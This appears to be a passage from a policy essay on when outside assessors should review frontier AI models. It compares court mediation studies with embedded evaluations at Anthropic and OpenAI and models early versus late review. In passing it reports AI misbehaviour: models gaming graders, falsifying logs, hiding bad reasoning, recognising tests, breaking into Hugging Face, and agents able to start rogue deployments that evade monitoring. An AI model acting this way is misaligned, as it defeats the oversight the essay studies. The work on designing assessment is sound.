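The longer study of research speed faced heavier restrictions. Its main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors. Anthropic allowed METR to say that it had removed material, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could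 and could not discuss.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of the difference this can make. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the unpublished version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but most readers would not have guessed that it meant 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

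Publishing the evidence also helps outsiders check the assessor. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that if assessors explain their evidence and methods, outside scientists can tell which assessors are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and thinks it gave readers enough information to interpret the events about as well as she could. Outsiders have much less information for interpreting the study of research speed.

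This is likely to be a bigger problem for early assessment than for late assessment. A late reviewer can often publish how a model behaved, because customers will soon see that for themselves. An assessor who watched the training would need to describe the data, graders and computing, which a developer wants to hide from competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a shortened report and giving the full one to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The board could then act on the details, but the public would have to trust both the assessor and the board.

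### Knowledge and attachment

An assessor can learn a great deal from long involvement. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight because they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. For the study of research speed, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers. The comparison is imperfect because METR was investigating different questions, but it could make its own estimate in the longer project, whereas in the shorter one it could mostly say whether Anthropic's argument held up.

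The drawback of early assessment is that assessors may later have to judge the results of their own advice. Suppose that in the second month of training an assessor recommends repairing a faulty grader and continuing rather than going back to an earlier checkpoint. By the fifth month the model passes its tests, but its written reasoning has become suspiciously tidy. One explanation is that the repair taught the model to hide its bad behaviour. Unlike a newcomer, the assessor who recommended the repair has a reason to prefer another explanation.

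Research on escalation suggests this worry is reasonable but doesn't show how large the effect would be. Managers in Schoorman's study gave better ratings to the employees they had chosen to hire, which is fairly close to an assessor grading a repair they had recommended. However, the finding that responsibility makes people stubborn has replicated poorly. The bias could also run the other way. An assessor whose warning the developer ignored in month two might be too eager to conclude in month five that the warning was right.

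METR's reviews show how advice and judgement can mix. While METR was preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review, so METR was partly judging a document it had helped to improve. Although this benefits the report, it makes it harder for readers to tell how well Anthropic reasons when nobody is correcting it.

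METR handled this better in May 2026. It published one review of Anthropic's risk report as first submitted and another covering the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. It advised readers to rely on the first. The same practice would work during training. An assessor could record a dated opinion on each checkpoint before recommending anything, and leave that opinion unaltered when the developer made changes.

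Knowing how the company trained the model is probably worth the risk that an assessor becomes too attached to an earlier recommendation. The developer can bring in a second person to check for that attachment, but a second person cannot make up for what neither of them knows about the training.

### Rotation, pooled funding and separate teams

Koivula and Tlaie propose making assessors move on from a company after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation limits how friendly with a company, or dependent on it, assessors become, but AI develops too fast for the long periods used in accounting. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between 28 October 2025 and 5 November 2026. At that pace, a five-year limit would allow more than twenty reviews before an assessor had to move on.

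A much shorter limit would waste what the assessors had learned, and few organisations could replace them. A company could instead rotate individuals. If two of METR's six people at Anthropic left after each major model, four would still know the systems, and their replacements could start by re-examining something the team had already approved. Rotation wouldn't reduce METR's dependence as an organisation on Anthropic's permission.

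Pooled funding would bring AI assessment closer to the Gujarat experiment. Koivula and Tlaie want each leading developer to pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would both choose and pay the assessors. Even $10 million would cover the computing for about 25 investigations as expensive as the one into the Hugging Face incident.

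Developers could still influence a fund that they finance. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, help set up the fund, but an independent non-profit would run it. They also want a protected channel through which assessors could report interference. Choosing among qualified assessors by lot and paying a second organisation to repeat some of the first one's tests, as in the Gujarat experiment, would strengthen the plan. Each developer would also need to promise access to whichever assessor the fund picked. Otherwise a company could pay its share and then turn away any assessor it disliked.

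Assessment needs two separate teams because of the attachment problem. One team would follow the training run, advise the developer and keep a dated record of its findings and recommendations. The other, preferably from a different organisation, would make the final judgement before release. Similarly, in the Ohio courts, the mediator discussed the case freely with both sides but had no part in deciding it.

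The second team should probably see the first team's findings, but only after forming its own initial view. Seeing them at the start might lead it to check only the problems already listed, but if it never saw them, it could miss behaviour that was visible halfway through training and gone by the end. Using two teams costs more and exposes the developer's secrets to more people, and few people are qualified to do the work. A cheaper version would keep one team for most of the work and bring in two or three outsiders to re-test only the faults that team had declared fixed.

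## How far court evidence applies to AI developers

Lawsuits and training runs both get more expensive as they go on, and in both an outsider can give an opinion early or late. That similarity makes court programs useful for the argument about AI, but the stages match only loosely:

| In a lawsuit | In AI development | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone files a complaint | A developer starts a project | A lawsuit begins with an alleged harm, while a new project may have no fault to find yet |
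| The two sides exchange evidence | The developer trains and tests the model | The evidence mostly exists before the exchange, while training creates the behaviour that assessors want to examine |
| A judge or jury decides at trial | The developer releases the model | A court imposes its decision, while a release is the developer's own choice |
| The two sides settle | The developer changes a decision | A settlement needs both sides and is easy to count, while a developer can act alone and nobody observes what it would otherwise have done |

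Court studies are evidence about when people act on an outsider's view, but they are almost no help with the second premise, that assessors can find enough of what matters during training. An evaluator who meets the two sides in the second month of a lawsuit arrives before most of the legal bills but after the car accident or broken contract, whereas an assessor in the second month of an AI project may arrive before the problem exists.

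The financial incentives also differ. Litigants who settle early share the legal fees they avoid, so both sides have a reason to listen. A developer that stops a training run saves the remaining cost but gives up a product it wanted. The comparison is closer when the developer fixes a problem instead of stopping, because an early warning can save it money, much as an early settlement saves legal fees.

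### No judge and no plaintiff

Parties to a lawsuit take a neutral evaluator's opinion seriously partly because it predicts what the court will decide. If the evaluator tells a defendant that a jury will probably award $100,000, the defendant can avoid that jury only by settling or getting the case dismissed. An assessor who tells a developer that its grader rewards cheating may not be predicting anyone's decision. The developer can disagree, release the model and may never hear about the problem again.

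Government action can sometimes put pressure on developers as a trial does on litigants. After the US order against Anthropic in June 2026, a developer could reasonably treat an outsider's warning as a hint of what officials might do. But a litigant knows that a trial is coming and roughly what the law requires, whereas the government and the developers had no agreed standard for how serious a fault had to be to justify government action. Because that threat is harder to predict, it gives a developer less reason to settle on any particular repair.

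A plaintiff can refuse a poor settlement offer, but nobody in a safety assessment represents the people a model might harm. The assessor has no claim of their own to give up and may not know who would be hurt. This matters because a compromise that suits both sides of a lawsuit can be useless for safety. If a repair takes three months and the developer wants no delay, agreeing on six weeks would not leave enough time to finish the repair.

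A court settlement is not necessarily just. FitzGibbon (1993), in *Appellate Settlement Conference Programs*, recalls the legal scholar Owen Fiss's fear that private settlements would deprive courts of cases through which they do justice and serve wider social goals. A safety assessment is supposed to lead to the correct decision, which is sometimes to proceed as planned. The rate at which developers give way to assessors would therefore be an even worse measure of success than the settlement rate is in court.

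Early findings also go out of date faster in AI. A finding about a half-trained model may no longer be true at release, as with o3's falsified logs, whereas an opinion about a car accident still concerns the same accident six months later, even if a witness changes their story. This is a reason to doubt the third premise, that people act more readily on a neutral view when it comes early. Lawsuits offer little evidence about this problem.

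### Predictions in a Mexican labour court

The best evidence on who needs to hear a neutral view comes from Mexico City's labour court, which mostly handles dismissed workers' claims for severance pay. *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) tested whether giving people a prediction of their own case's outcome would lead more of them to settle.

In the 2016 part of the study, both sides were more optimistic about winning than the researchers' statistical model. Workers thought on average that they had a 79% chance, while the model's estimate was 41%. The employers' lawyers put their own side's chance at 68%, compared with the 59% that the model implied. Only 27% of the workers surveyed knew that the law entitled them to 90 days' wages.

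The researchers built the model from the records of finished cases. They entered details such as the worker's wage, hours and years in the job, and printed a single sheet showing what similar workers had typically received. A member of the research team spent about five minutes explaining it. At the hearings, people could then negotiate with help from a court conciliator, a neutral employee who encourages settlement. The researchers decided at random which cases, or which days' cases, would get predictions, and repeated the experiment at three stages:

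| When people received the prediction | Settled without it | Increase with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before filing a lawsuit | 39% within two months | 6.4 points |
| At the first hearing | 16% on the day | 3.9 points |
| At a hearing at any stage | 6% on the day | About 5 points |

*Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such experiments, reports 1,838 cases in the first-hearing sample and 1,097 in the mixed-stage sample. In the mixed-stage sample, the researchers asked one group to meet with a conciliator instead of giving them a prediction. This raised settlements by about as much as the prediction did.

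Timing seems to have made little difference to the prediction's effect. Sadka and colleagues moved the prediction to first hearings because they thought it might work better earlier, but the increase in settlements was about the same size and only of borderline statistical significance. Relative to the number of cases that would have settled anyway, the increase was much smaller. This is the closest the court research comes to directly testing the third premise with a neutral opinion, and the result doesn't support the premise. The test is imperfect because the researchers did not randomly assign similar cases to an early or a late prediction, the three samples covered different industries, and the wording of the sheet changed.

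The prediction's effect depended far more on whether the worker was present. Workers attended only about 18% of the hearings, leaving the rest to their lawyers. When the worker was there, the prediction raised the same-day settlement rate by 15.5 percentage points across hearings at all stages and by 14.1 points at first hearings. It had almost no effect when only the lawyer was there.

The court records are evidence against the possibility that lawyers passed the sheet on later and their clients settled after thinking it over. About three and a half years afterwards, many more cases had settled in every group, but the prediction still raised the settlement rate by 11 percentage points where the worker had been present and had no effect where the worker had been absent.

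Sadka and colleagues suspect that private lawyers had reasons not to tell their clients about the prediction. These lawyers typically charged a fee to file the case and took about 30% of any award. A lawyer with dozens of cases can take risks with each one, but a worker who has just lost a job has only one case and needs the money soon. The prediction worked only for workers with private lawyers, although the group with public lawyers was small.

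Workers chose whether to attend, so those who came may have been more willing to settle. The court assigned hearing times at random, and workers were more likely to attend at some hours than others. The researchers used this variation to account for the workers' choice, and the result hardly changed. They also tested a leaflet that advertised the conciliators without predicting anything. It had no effect, so being handed a leaflet by a friendly researcher was not enough to produce the result.

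Settling was probably good for the typical worker, though a few may have given up a large award. Cases with predictions were 6.5 percentage points more likely than the other cases to end in a settlement, and 7.3 points less likely to end in a ruling that gave the worker nothing. The average amount that workers received did not clearly rise, but more of them received something.

The prediction did not have to fully convince the workers. Before filing, they put their chance of winning at 89%, and after seeing the prediction they lowered it by an average of only 6 percentage points. If executives are similar, an assessor may be able to change a developer's decision even when the developer still thinks the assessor is too pessimistic.

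### Who has to hear the finding

Like the workers, an executive depends on specialists who know more and may want something different. The head of a training run may have a bonus or reputation that depends on the launch. If assessors give their findings only to that person, the executive may get a softened version or nothing.

But the worker in Mexico lived with the result of their own decision, while at a frontier developer the executive decides and the public bears much of the risk. Bringing the executive into the meeting helps if bad news isn't reaching them, but not if they hear it clearly and don't care enough. An executive is also far better informed than someone using a court for the first time, so an outsider may have less to correct.

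An AI safety assessor also could not offer the same kind of prediction. The Mexican model drew on thousands of finished cases, but nobody has records of thousands of frontier training runs and the harm that followed each one. The assessor would have to rely on judgement, which an executive can more easily dismiss.

Appeals in Michigan show a similar pattern to the Mexican hearings. McNally reports in *Lessons Learned in the Court of Appeals Settlement Program* that 40% of cases settled when people with the power to decide attended for every side, 33% when only one side's decision-maker came, and 17% when none did. These figures are weaker evidence than the Mexican experiments, because McNally had not done a full statistical analysis and people who expect to settle are more likely to bring someone who can sign the agreement. Still, most of the difference came from having one side's decision-maker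 there, which is encouraging because an AI assessment usually has only one side with a decision to make.

Mediators can't do their job properly unless someone present has authority to settle, according to an article published by the Federal Bar Association (2009). The article also reports that mediation by telephone succeeded about as often as mediation in person in one federal appeals court. Most of Michigan's mediators, however, thought telephone sessions worked less well. Even if they do, a call with the executive who can stop a training run is probably better than an in-person meeting with someone who can't.

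Boards are harder to involve, because they meet rarely and decide as a group. Michigan had this problem with city councils and school boards, which could not easily meet in private to negotiate. The court asked them to send someone influential, such as the city manager or school superintendent, and accepted that no deal was final until the full council or board approved it. An AI developer could send its chief executive to hear a finding during training, then have the board confirm any decision to continue despite a serious warning.

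The board should get the finding directly from the assessor, though. Stelling and colleagues quote a version of Anthropic's safety framework in which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework first decide to deploy a model, then share that decision and any outside feedback with the board and a separate oversight trust before going ahead. This gives directors a chance to object, but they receive the outside criticism from two people who have already decided to proceed. Those two are in a position uncomfortably close to that of the Mexican lawyers. Even if they are honest, they may describe a warning as something they have dealt with.

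Charnock and colleagues want developers to make a senior safety employee formally accountable for responding to assessors. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, in the worst cases, eventually to government. They acknowledge that the employee might play down difficult findings or lack the authority to act on them. Their proposal would work better if the assessor could speak to the board without first having to show that the employee had failed.

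Most findings don't need a board. During METR's pilot at Anthropic, the company took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some AI agents unmonitored, although METR's report described no formal procedure for escalating concerns. An engineer can make an easy repair that nobody opposes. The executive needs to hear the finding when the response might be to stop a run, discard weeks of training or miss a launch date, because an engineer can't make those decisions alone.

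### Which findings carry over

The court findings vary a good deal in how well they apply to AI:

| Court finding | How far it transfers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advice has more effect when the decision-maker hears it directly | With some confidence | A randomised experiment supports it, and executives also depend on intermediaries |
| People can change course after spending heavily | With some confidence | Many appeals settle, and developers have restricted or delayed nearly finished models |
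| Participants' praise is a poor sign that anything changed | With some confidence | People can enjoy a useful conversation in any field and then do what they had planned |
| Earlier sessions lead to more agreements | As a hypothesis | The studies disagree, and early findings about a model can go out of date |
| Ordering people to attend produces more agreements in total | As a hypothesis | A developer can attend while withholding what the assessor needs |
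| Neutrals who give their views get more agreements | As a hypothesis | Neutrals may speak up mainly when the two sides are already close |
| A neutral's knowledge of the subject makes no difference | Not at all | An AI assessor has to discover the fault before discussing it |
| Particular settlement rates, savings or best months for a session | Not at all | They depend on court timetables, legal fees and the mix of disputes |

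The finding about heavy spending needs a caution, because late agreement is still possible. Plaintiff Magazine's *Appellate mediation in California* warns that positions are likely to have hardened by the time of an appeal, yet it reports that more than 60% of cases in one mediation program settled between 2000 and 2007. Some would have settled without a mediator, and the figure doesn't show that waiting does no harm.

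Participants' enthusiasm is misleading partly because courts often test new ideas in pilot programs. Edwards points out in *Renovating the Multi-Door Courthouse* that keen supporters tend to run these pilots and that people behave differently when researchers are watching. Most participants in the Northern District of California's early neutral evaluation program said they would use it again, but nobody volunteered when the court allowed it. Edwards instead studied mediation in a court's ordinary work and found that waiting longer to mediate was only weakly related to settlement, while the choice of mediator mattered a great deal.

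The same caution applies to AI because the first embedded assessments were also pilots, run by people who believed in them at companies that had agreed to take part.

### A direct test

A proper test would randomly assign assessment dates to models of similar size and purpose from several developers, such as regular updates to their mid-priced products. When a developer finished planning a model's post-training, an outside organisation would draw a date either a third of the way through post-training or three weeks before the planned release. Equally skilled assessors would then spend the same number of days on each model.

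Before hearing the assessment results, the executive in charge would write down the company's plans for the rest of the training run and the release, and seal the document. Reviewers who did not know the assessment date would later compare those plans with what the company did. The difference would be a fair estimate of how much the assessment changed the company's decisions, though some plans would have changed anyway.

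A separate team should test every model at release and record the serious faults that remain. Those faults should be the main result, rather than the number of changes, because a developer has more left to change early on. The study would also have to count every model in the group it was randomly assigned to. Leaving out models that developers cancelled before a late assessment would distort the comparison, just as leaving out lawsuits that settle before a late mediation session does.

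This design would show which date works better but not why. Early assessors might do worse because they found less, or because developers ignored what they found. A second experiment could separate these explanations. Assessors would test every model early, then randomly choose which minor findings to report immediately and which to hold until shortly before release. Since all the findings would date from the same early test, any difference in how developers responded would come from when they were told. Assessors would have to report serious findings immediately, because an experiment doesn't justify leaving a dangerous fault in place. The results would therefore cover only minor problems, which developers find easiest to fix.

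There may be too few models for either experiment to detect a moderate effect of timing, though a small study could detect a very large one. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose late assessment changes an important decision for 30% of models and early assessment for 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need roughly 90 models in each group. If six developers each entered five models a year, this would take about six years, and the first models would be out of date by then. If the percentages were instead 20% and 70%, about 15 models in each group would be enough, and the study could finish in a year.

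Models from the same company are not independent either. If early assessors find a broken grader in one model, the developer will probably fix it in the next one too, even if that model was assigned to late assessment. This would make the early and late groups look more alike than they should. Assigning whole companies to early or late assessment would reduce the problem, but with six companies there would be only three in each group.

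Developers would also have to give up control over the date. Charnock and colleagues note that even an ordinary unannounced visit is difficult, because the company has to vet the assessors, prepare secure computers and find staff to help, and may have to pause a large training run. Developers could prepare for both dates and learn only at the last moment which one was drawn, but they might not use some of that preparation.

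Courts have far more cases to study than AI developers do, yet they have run few experiments. Sadka and colleagues cite a review that found only 50 randomised studies in the American legal system between 1963 and 2015. A developer could start cheaply by planting a faulty grader in dozens of small training runs and randomly varying when an outsider tells each team about it. This would provide data, but a team that has spent a few thousand dollars has much less reason to resist changing course than one that has spent $360 million.

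## Comparing one review, staged reviews and continuous assessment

Nobody has yet run an experiment comparing early and late assessment of frontier models, so developers and assessors are choosing schedules without that evidence. Outside assessors can review a model once, review it at several stages or assess it continuously.

| Schedule | When outsiders do their work |
|---|---|
| One review before release | In the last days or weeks before launch |
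| Fixed stages | At points that every model passes, such as the start of internal deployment |
| Event-triggered review | After a change that both sides listed in advance, such as a jump in capability |
| Periodic review | On set dates, such as every three months |
| Unannounced check | On a date that only the assessor knows |
| Continuous presence | All year round |

Charnock and colleagues compare most of these schedules in their paper on embedded assessments. They treat the length of a visit as a separate choice. Assessors can stay for a fixed number of weeks or until they have answered an agreed list of questions. They leave out the review just before release because it usually requires only remote access to the final checkpoint.

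### The case for and against each schedule

One review before release takes the least work and covers the version the public will use. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in.

Reviews at fixed stages can each come just before a decision. The AI Security Institute has suggested testing at intervals across a model's life, for example when a model in training surpasses the best existing one. But the boundaries between stages are unclear. A developer may add another round of post-training after the post-training review has finished, and the assessors would then have approved only an earlier version of the model.

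Event-triggered reviews let assessors focus on changes in risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as new tools for the model, wider permissions for AI agents, or the failure of a safeguard. Often only the developer can see that a trigger has occurred, so assessors depend on the developer to tell them promptly. Some triggers, such as a serious incident, also bring assessors in only after harm has occurred.

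With periodic reviews, nobody has to decide whether a review is due. Assessors can check whether the developer has fixed problems found in earlier reviews and can compare results over time. But a ten-week training run could start and finish between two quarterly visits. The developer also knows when the assessors are coming, so it can tidy its documents and prepare its staff.

Unannounced checks make that preparation harder. Inspectors already use them for nuclear material, drug factories and British restaurants. They are awkward to arrange at an AI company, and Charnock and colleagues add that surprise helps little when a developer couldn't easily alter the evidence anyway. Several months of training records may be hard to alter, but an engineer can easily rehearse an account of a repair.

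Continuous presence avoids the gaps between separate reviews. Assessors learn the developer's systems once, notice changes as they happen and can follow a repair until it works. The United States does this in other industries, with at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and permanent supervisors at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. However, it takes many people, and assessors may grow too close to the company.

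Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment now, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Where it isn't yet possible, they would accept periodic reviews plus extra ones after important events. Brundage and colleagues prefer to combine periodic reviews of slow-moving things such as safety culture, extra reviews after releases and incidents, and software that monitors whatever changes daily. Both groups worry about findings going out of date, and Brundage and colleagues think findings can become misleading within days or weeks.

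The comparison with banks and nuclear plants is limited because inspectors there work for regulators with legal powers over the company, and assessors at an AI developer mostly don't. Working on site all year should help assessors find more problems, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

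### Embedded assessments in 2026

The first embedded assessments were short. METR's one-off visit to Anthropic in March lasted three weeks, with only a tentative plan for another.

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face incident grew from two days to six. Charnock and colleagues explain that OpenAI agreed to two more visits so the assessors could clear up questions and address gaps in the records. This is a good argument for flexible review lengths, since a strict two-day limit would have left those questions open. Even with the extra time, the assessors could not query the model involved or directly inspect data from the relevant systems.

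In September, the chief executives of both companies promised much more. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", covering training processes as well as finished models. He also promised them desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged employee-like access too, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

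Anthropic started first, with a METR team in October, and 春夏冬 reports that the team has nearly the same permissions as the company's own risk assessors.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Terms |
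|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the people or systems controlling them | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |

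METR's project closely resembles the training-run assessment that Apollo Research had proposed. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will be able to sample checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, and OpenAI's monitoring records. But if the training run has already finished, the findings can change only how OpenAI repairs that model or trains the next one.

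Apollo Research's project is the broadest. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do so during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. One team will therefore follow the same concern through several stages, which teams working on separate reviews might not be able to do.

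Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce likewise states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages.

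Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These limits matter more during training than just before release, because an assessor in the middle of a run needs to know what the engineers are worried about, while a reviewer of a finished model can learn a lot from the model alone.

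OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. That expectation is plausible because Transluce and OpenAI already intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public might never learn about a problem it finds in one. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, which may be more useful for changing a decision than informing the public.

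Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also requires time to fix any problems assessors find before the findings are published. This condition is easy to accept during training, but just before release it could mean that customers start using the model before they can read about its faults.

It is too early to judge the results. Transluce's six weeks have barely begun, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027.

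### Four companies in one month

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR tried a review that didn't depend on any company's launch date, assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to the most capable models it was using internally, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and supervised them.

METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that keeps running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down. It also expected this to change considerably within months.

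This schedule has a clear advantage over a review before release, because it covers a model that the developer never plans to sell. It also puts several companies through the same process at the same time. Its weakness is that the findings were not tied to a decision. An executive who reads in May about agents from March can adjust the agents' permissions, but there is no launch to force a decision.

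The findings also became outdated quickly. METR published the report on 19 May, two months after the assessment ended, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. On a quarterly schedule, METR would have started another assessment in mid-May. It might still have missed the danger, but it would have been looking at more recent models. METR instead tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

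Participation was unusually voluntary. A company could leave without public notice until it approved the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. This option probably helped bring four competitors into one pilot, but it would be a poor rule for a permanent system.

### A simple model of finding and acting

A little algebra helps in choosing between these schedules. Let D be the chance that a review finds a serious problem and A the chance that the developer changes course as a result. Early review does better than late review when:

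D(early) × A(early) > D(late) × A(late)

Suppose that an early review finds 30% of serious problems and the developer acts on 70% of what it hears. A late review finds 70%, but by then the developer acts on only 30%. The two reviews tie, since 0.3 × 0.7 and 0.7 × 0.3 both equal 0.21. (All the figures in this model are invented except where they come from the Ohio courts.)

A developer could also have both reviews. Suppose that the late review finds everything the early one found, plus more, and that the developer reconsiders any finding it ignored the first time. The chance of a changed decision then has three parts:

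- **Acting on an early finding at once:** 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21
- **Ignoring an early finding but acting when it comes up again:** 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027
- **Acting on a problem that only the late review found:** 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

The total is 0.357, so both reviews together change far more than either does alone. Very little of this comes from raising a rejected finding a second time, since the total would still be 0.33 if a developer that had rejected a finding once always rejected it again.

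Early review is worth more if some problems can't be detected later. Suppose that a third of the problems it finds, or 10% of all serious problems, can no longer be detected by the time of the late review, which still finds 70% of the total. The combined figure rises slightly, to 0.378, of which 0.07 comes from problems that no late review could have caught.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If the early review raises several faults that later training removes anyway, the developer may take the late review less seriously. If its chance of acting on the late review falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the combined figure drops to 0.308, which is still much better than the figure for one review.

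The damage could be worse on the next model, because the developer would distrust both reviews from the start. If it acted on only 40% of early findings and 10% of late ones, the combined figure would be 0.178, worse than the 0.21 for a single late review by assessors with a good reputation. This supports Apollo's advice to leave easily checked faults until the end.

| Case | Early only | Late only | Both |
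|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.357 |
| Some problems visible only early | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.378 |
| False alarms weaken the late review | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.308 |
| False alarms weaken both reviews | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.178 |
| Timing effect the size of Ohio's | 0.163 | 0.319 | 0.408 |

The last row replaces the invented values of A with figures based on the Ohio mediation study, where earlier sessions settled slightly more often (r = .088). If that correlation is treated as a gap of 8.8 percentage points centered on 50%, developers would act on 54.4% of early findings and 45.6% of late ones. This is only an illustration, since timing may not have caused the Ohio result.

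With these figures, an early review has to find at least 84% as many serious problems as a late review (45.6 ÷ 54.4) to change as many decisions. If the late review finds 70% of serious problems, the early one has to find about 59%. If the early review finds 30%, it changes about half as many decisions as the late one.

The tie in the starting figures depends on developers being 2.3 times as willing to act early as late. The same method gives a ratio of only about 1.6 (62% against 38%) even for the Ohio court with the largest gap, 24 points. The case for replacing late review with early review therefore requires either a much larger effect of timing than in Ohio or early tests that find nearly as much as late ones. The case for adding early review to late review requires much less, since doing so raises the figure in the Ohio row from 0.319 to 0.408.

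The model gives every changed decision the same value, so a repair in month two counts as much as one in month six, even though the earlier repair may prevent harm during internal use.

A is also easy to overestimate for an early review, because the developer's staff might have found the problem later anyway. If they would have fixed half of the problems counted in the 0.21, the early review's true figure is 0.105, and the late review is clearly better instead of tied.

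### Costs and scarce assessors

Another assumption of the model is that an early review does not weaken the late one. This is doubtful, because few organisations can do the work. Charnock and colleagues expect that assessors will have to move staff away from pre-release reviews and from research.

Suppose one team splits its time between the two reviews, so that the early one finds 20% of serious problems and the late one finds 50%. With the starting values of A, the combined figure is 0.248, which is still better than the 0.21 from spending all the time on a late review. With the Ohio values, it is 0.287, which is worse than the 0.319 from a late review alone. Splitting a fixed team's time is worthwhile only if developers are much more willing to act early. If they aren't, early assessment needs extra people.

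The number of assessors needed would grow quickly. Six Apollo staff working full time for four months would use about 35 times as much staff time as METR's one-person pilot at Anthropic. If each of the six companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors also hosted a permanent team of six, they would need 36 assessors. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for each company to host several organisations with different expertise. Three teams of six at each company would require 108 assessors.

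Hosting assessors also takes up the developer's staff time, but Charnock and colleagues point out that companies already do much of this work for new employees, and suggest using standard contracts and having one staff member coordinate each visit. Continuous presence avoids repeating the set-up every quarter. An incident can cost far more than any of this. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" after the Hugging Face break-in, though the comparison is fair only if assessors would have prevented the incident.

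Assessors can save effort by testing lightly at every stage and looking harder only where something seems wrong. Early in its work, the AI Security Institute described three levels of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. Fuller tests with some manual work took another one to two weeks, and attacks by experts or studies with human volunteers took several weeks. The institute did not know how often the light tests would miss something that the heavy ones would find.

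This approach probably works better for detecting dangerous skills than hidden motives. A sudden improvement on a simple hacking test is a useful warning. Perfect behaviour on a simple honesty test is less informative, because the model may only have recognised the test. Assessors should therefore inspect some training records in depth for signs of hidden motives, even when the light tests look fine.

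### What each review should decide

A review may change nothing if no decision is due when it ends, so each one should answer a question that the developer is about to face:

| Point in development | Question for the review |
|---|---|
| Before training | Which results would make the developer pause, and when will outsiders get access? |
| After pre-training | Does the model already need tighter security or different data for the next stage? |
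| During post-training | Is any fault serious enough to justify going back to an earlier checkpoint? |
| Before wide internal use | Who may use the model, and what may it do without permission? |
| Before release | Should the developer launch, to whom, and with which safeguards? |
| After release | Do the earlier conclusions still hold? |

The review before training takes the least work, because there is no model to test. That is also the best time to agree on terms, since the developer doesn't yet know which findings will embarrass it.

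Assessors working during post-training can usefully report that a particular grader rewards cheating, how much work it would take to go back and fix this today, and how much more it would take by next week. They should not try to predict whether the finished model will be safe. If the evidence is unclear, they can leave a written question for the team that reviews the model before release.

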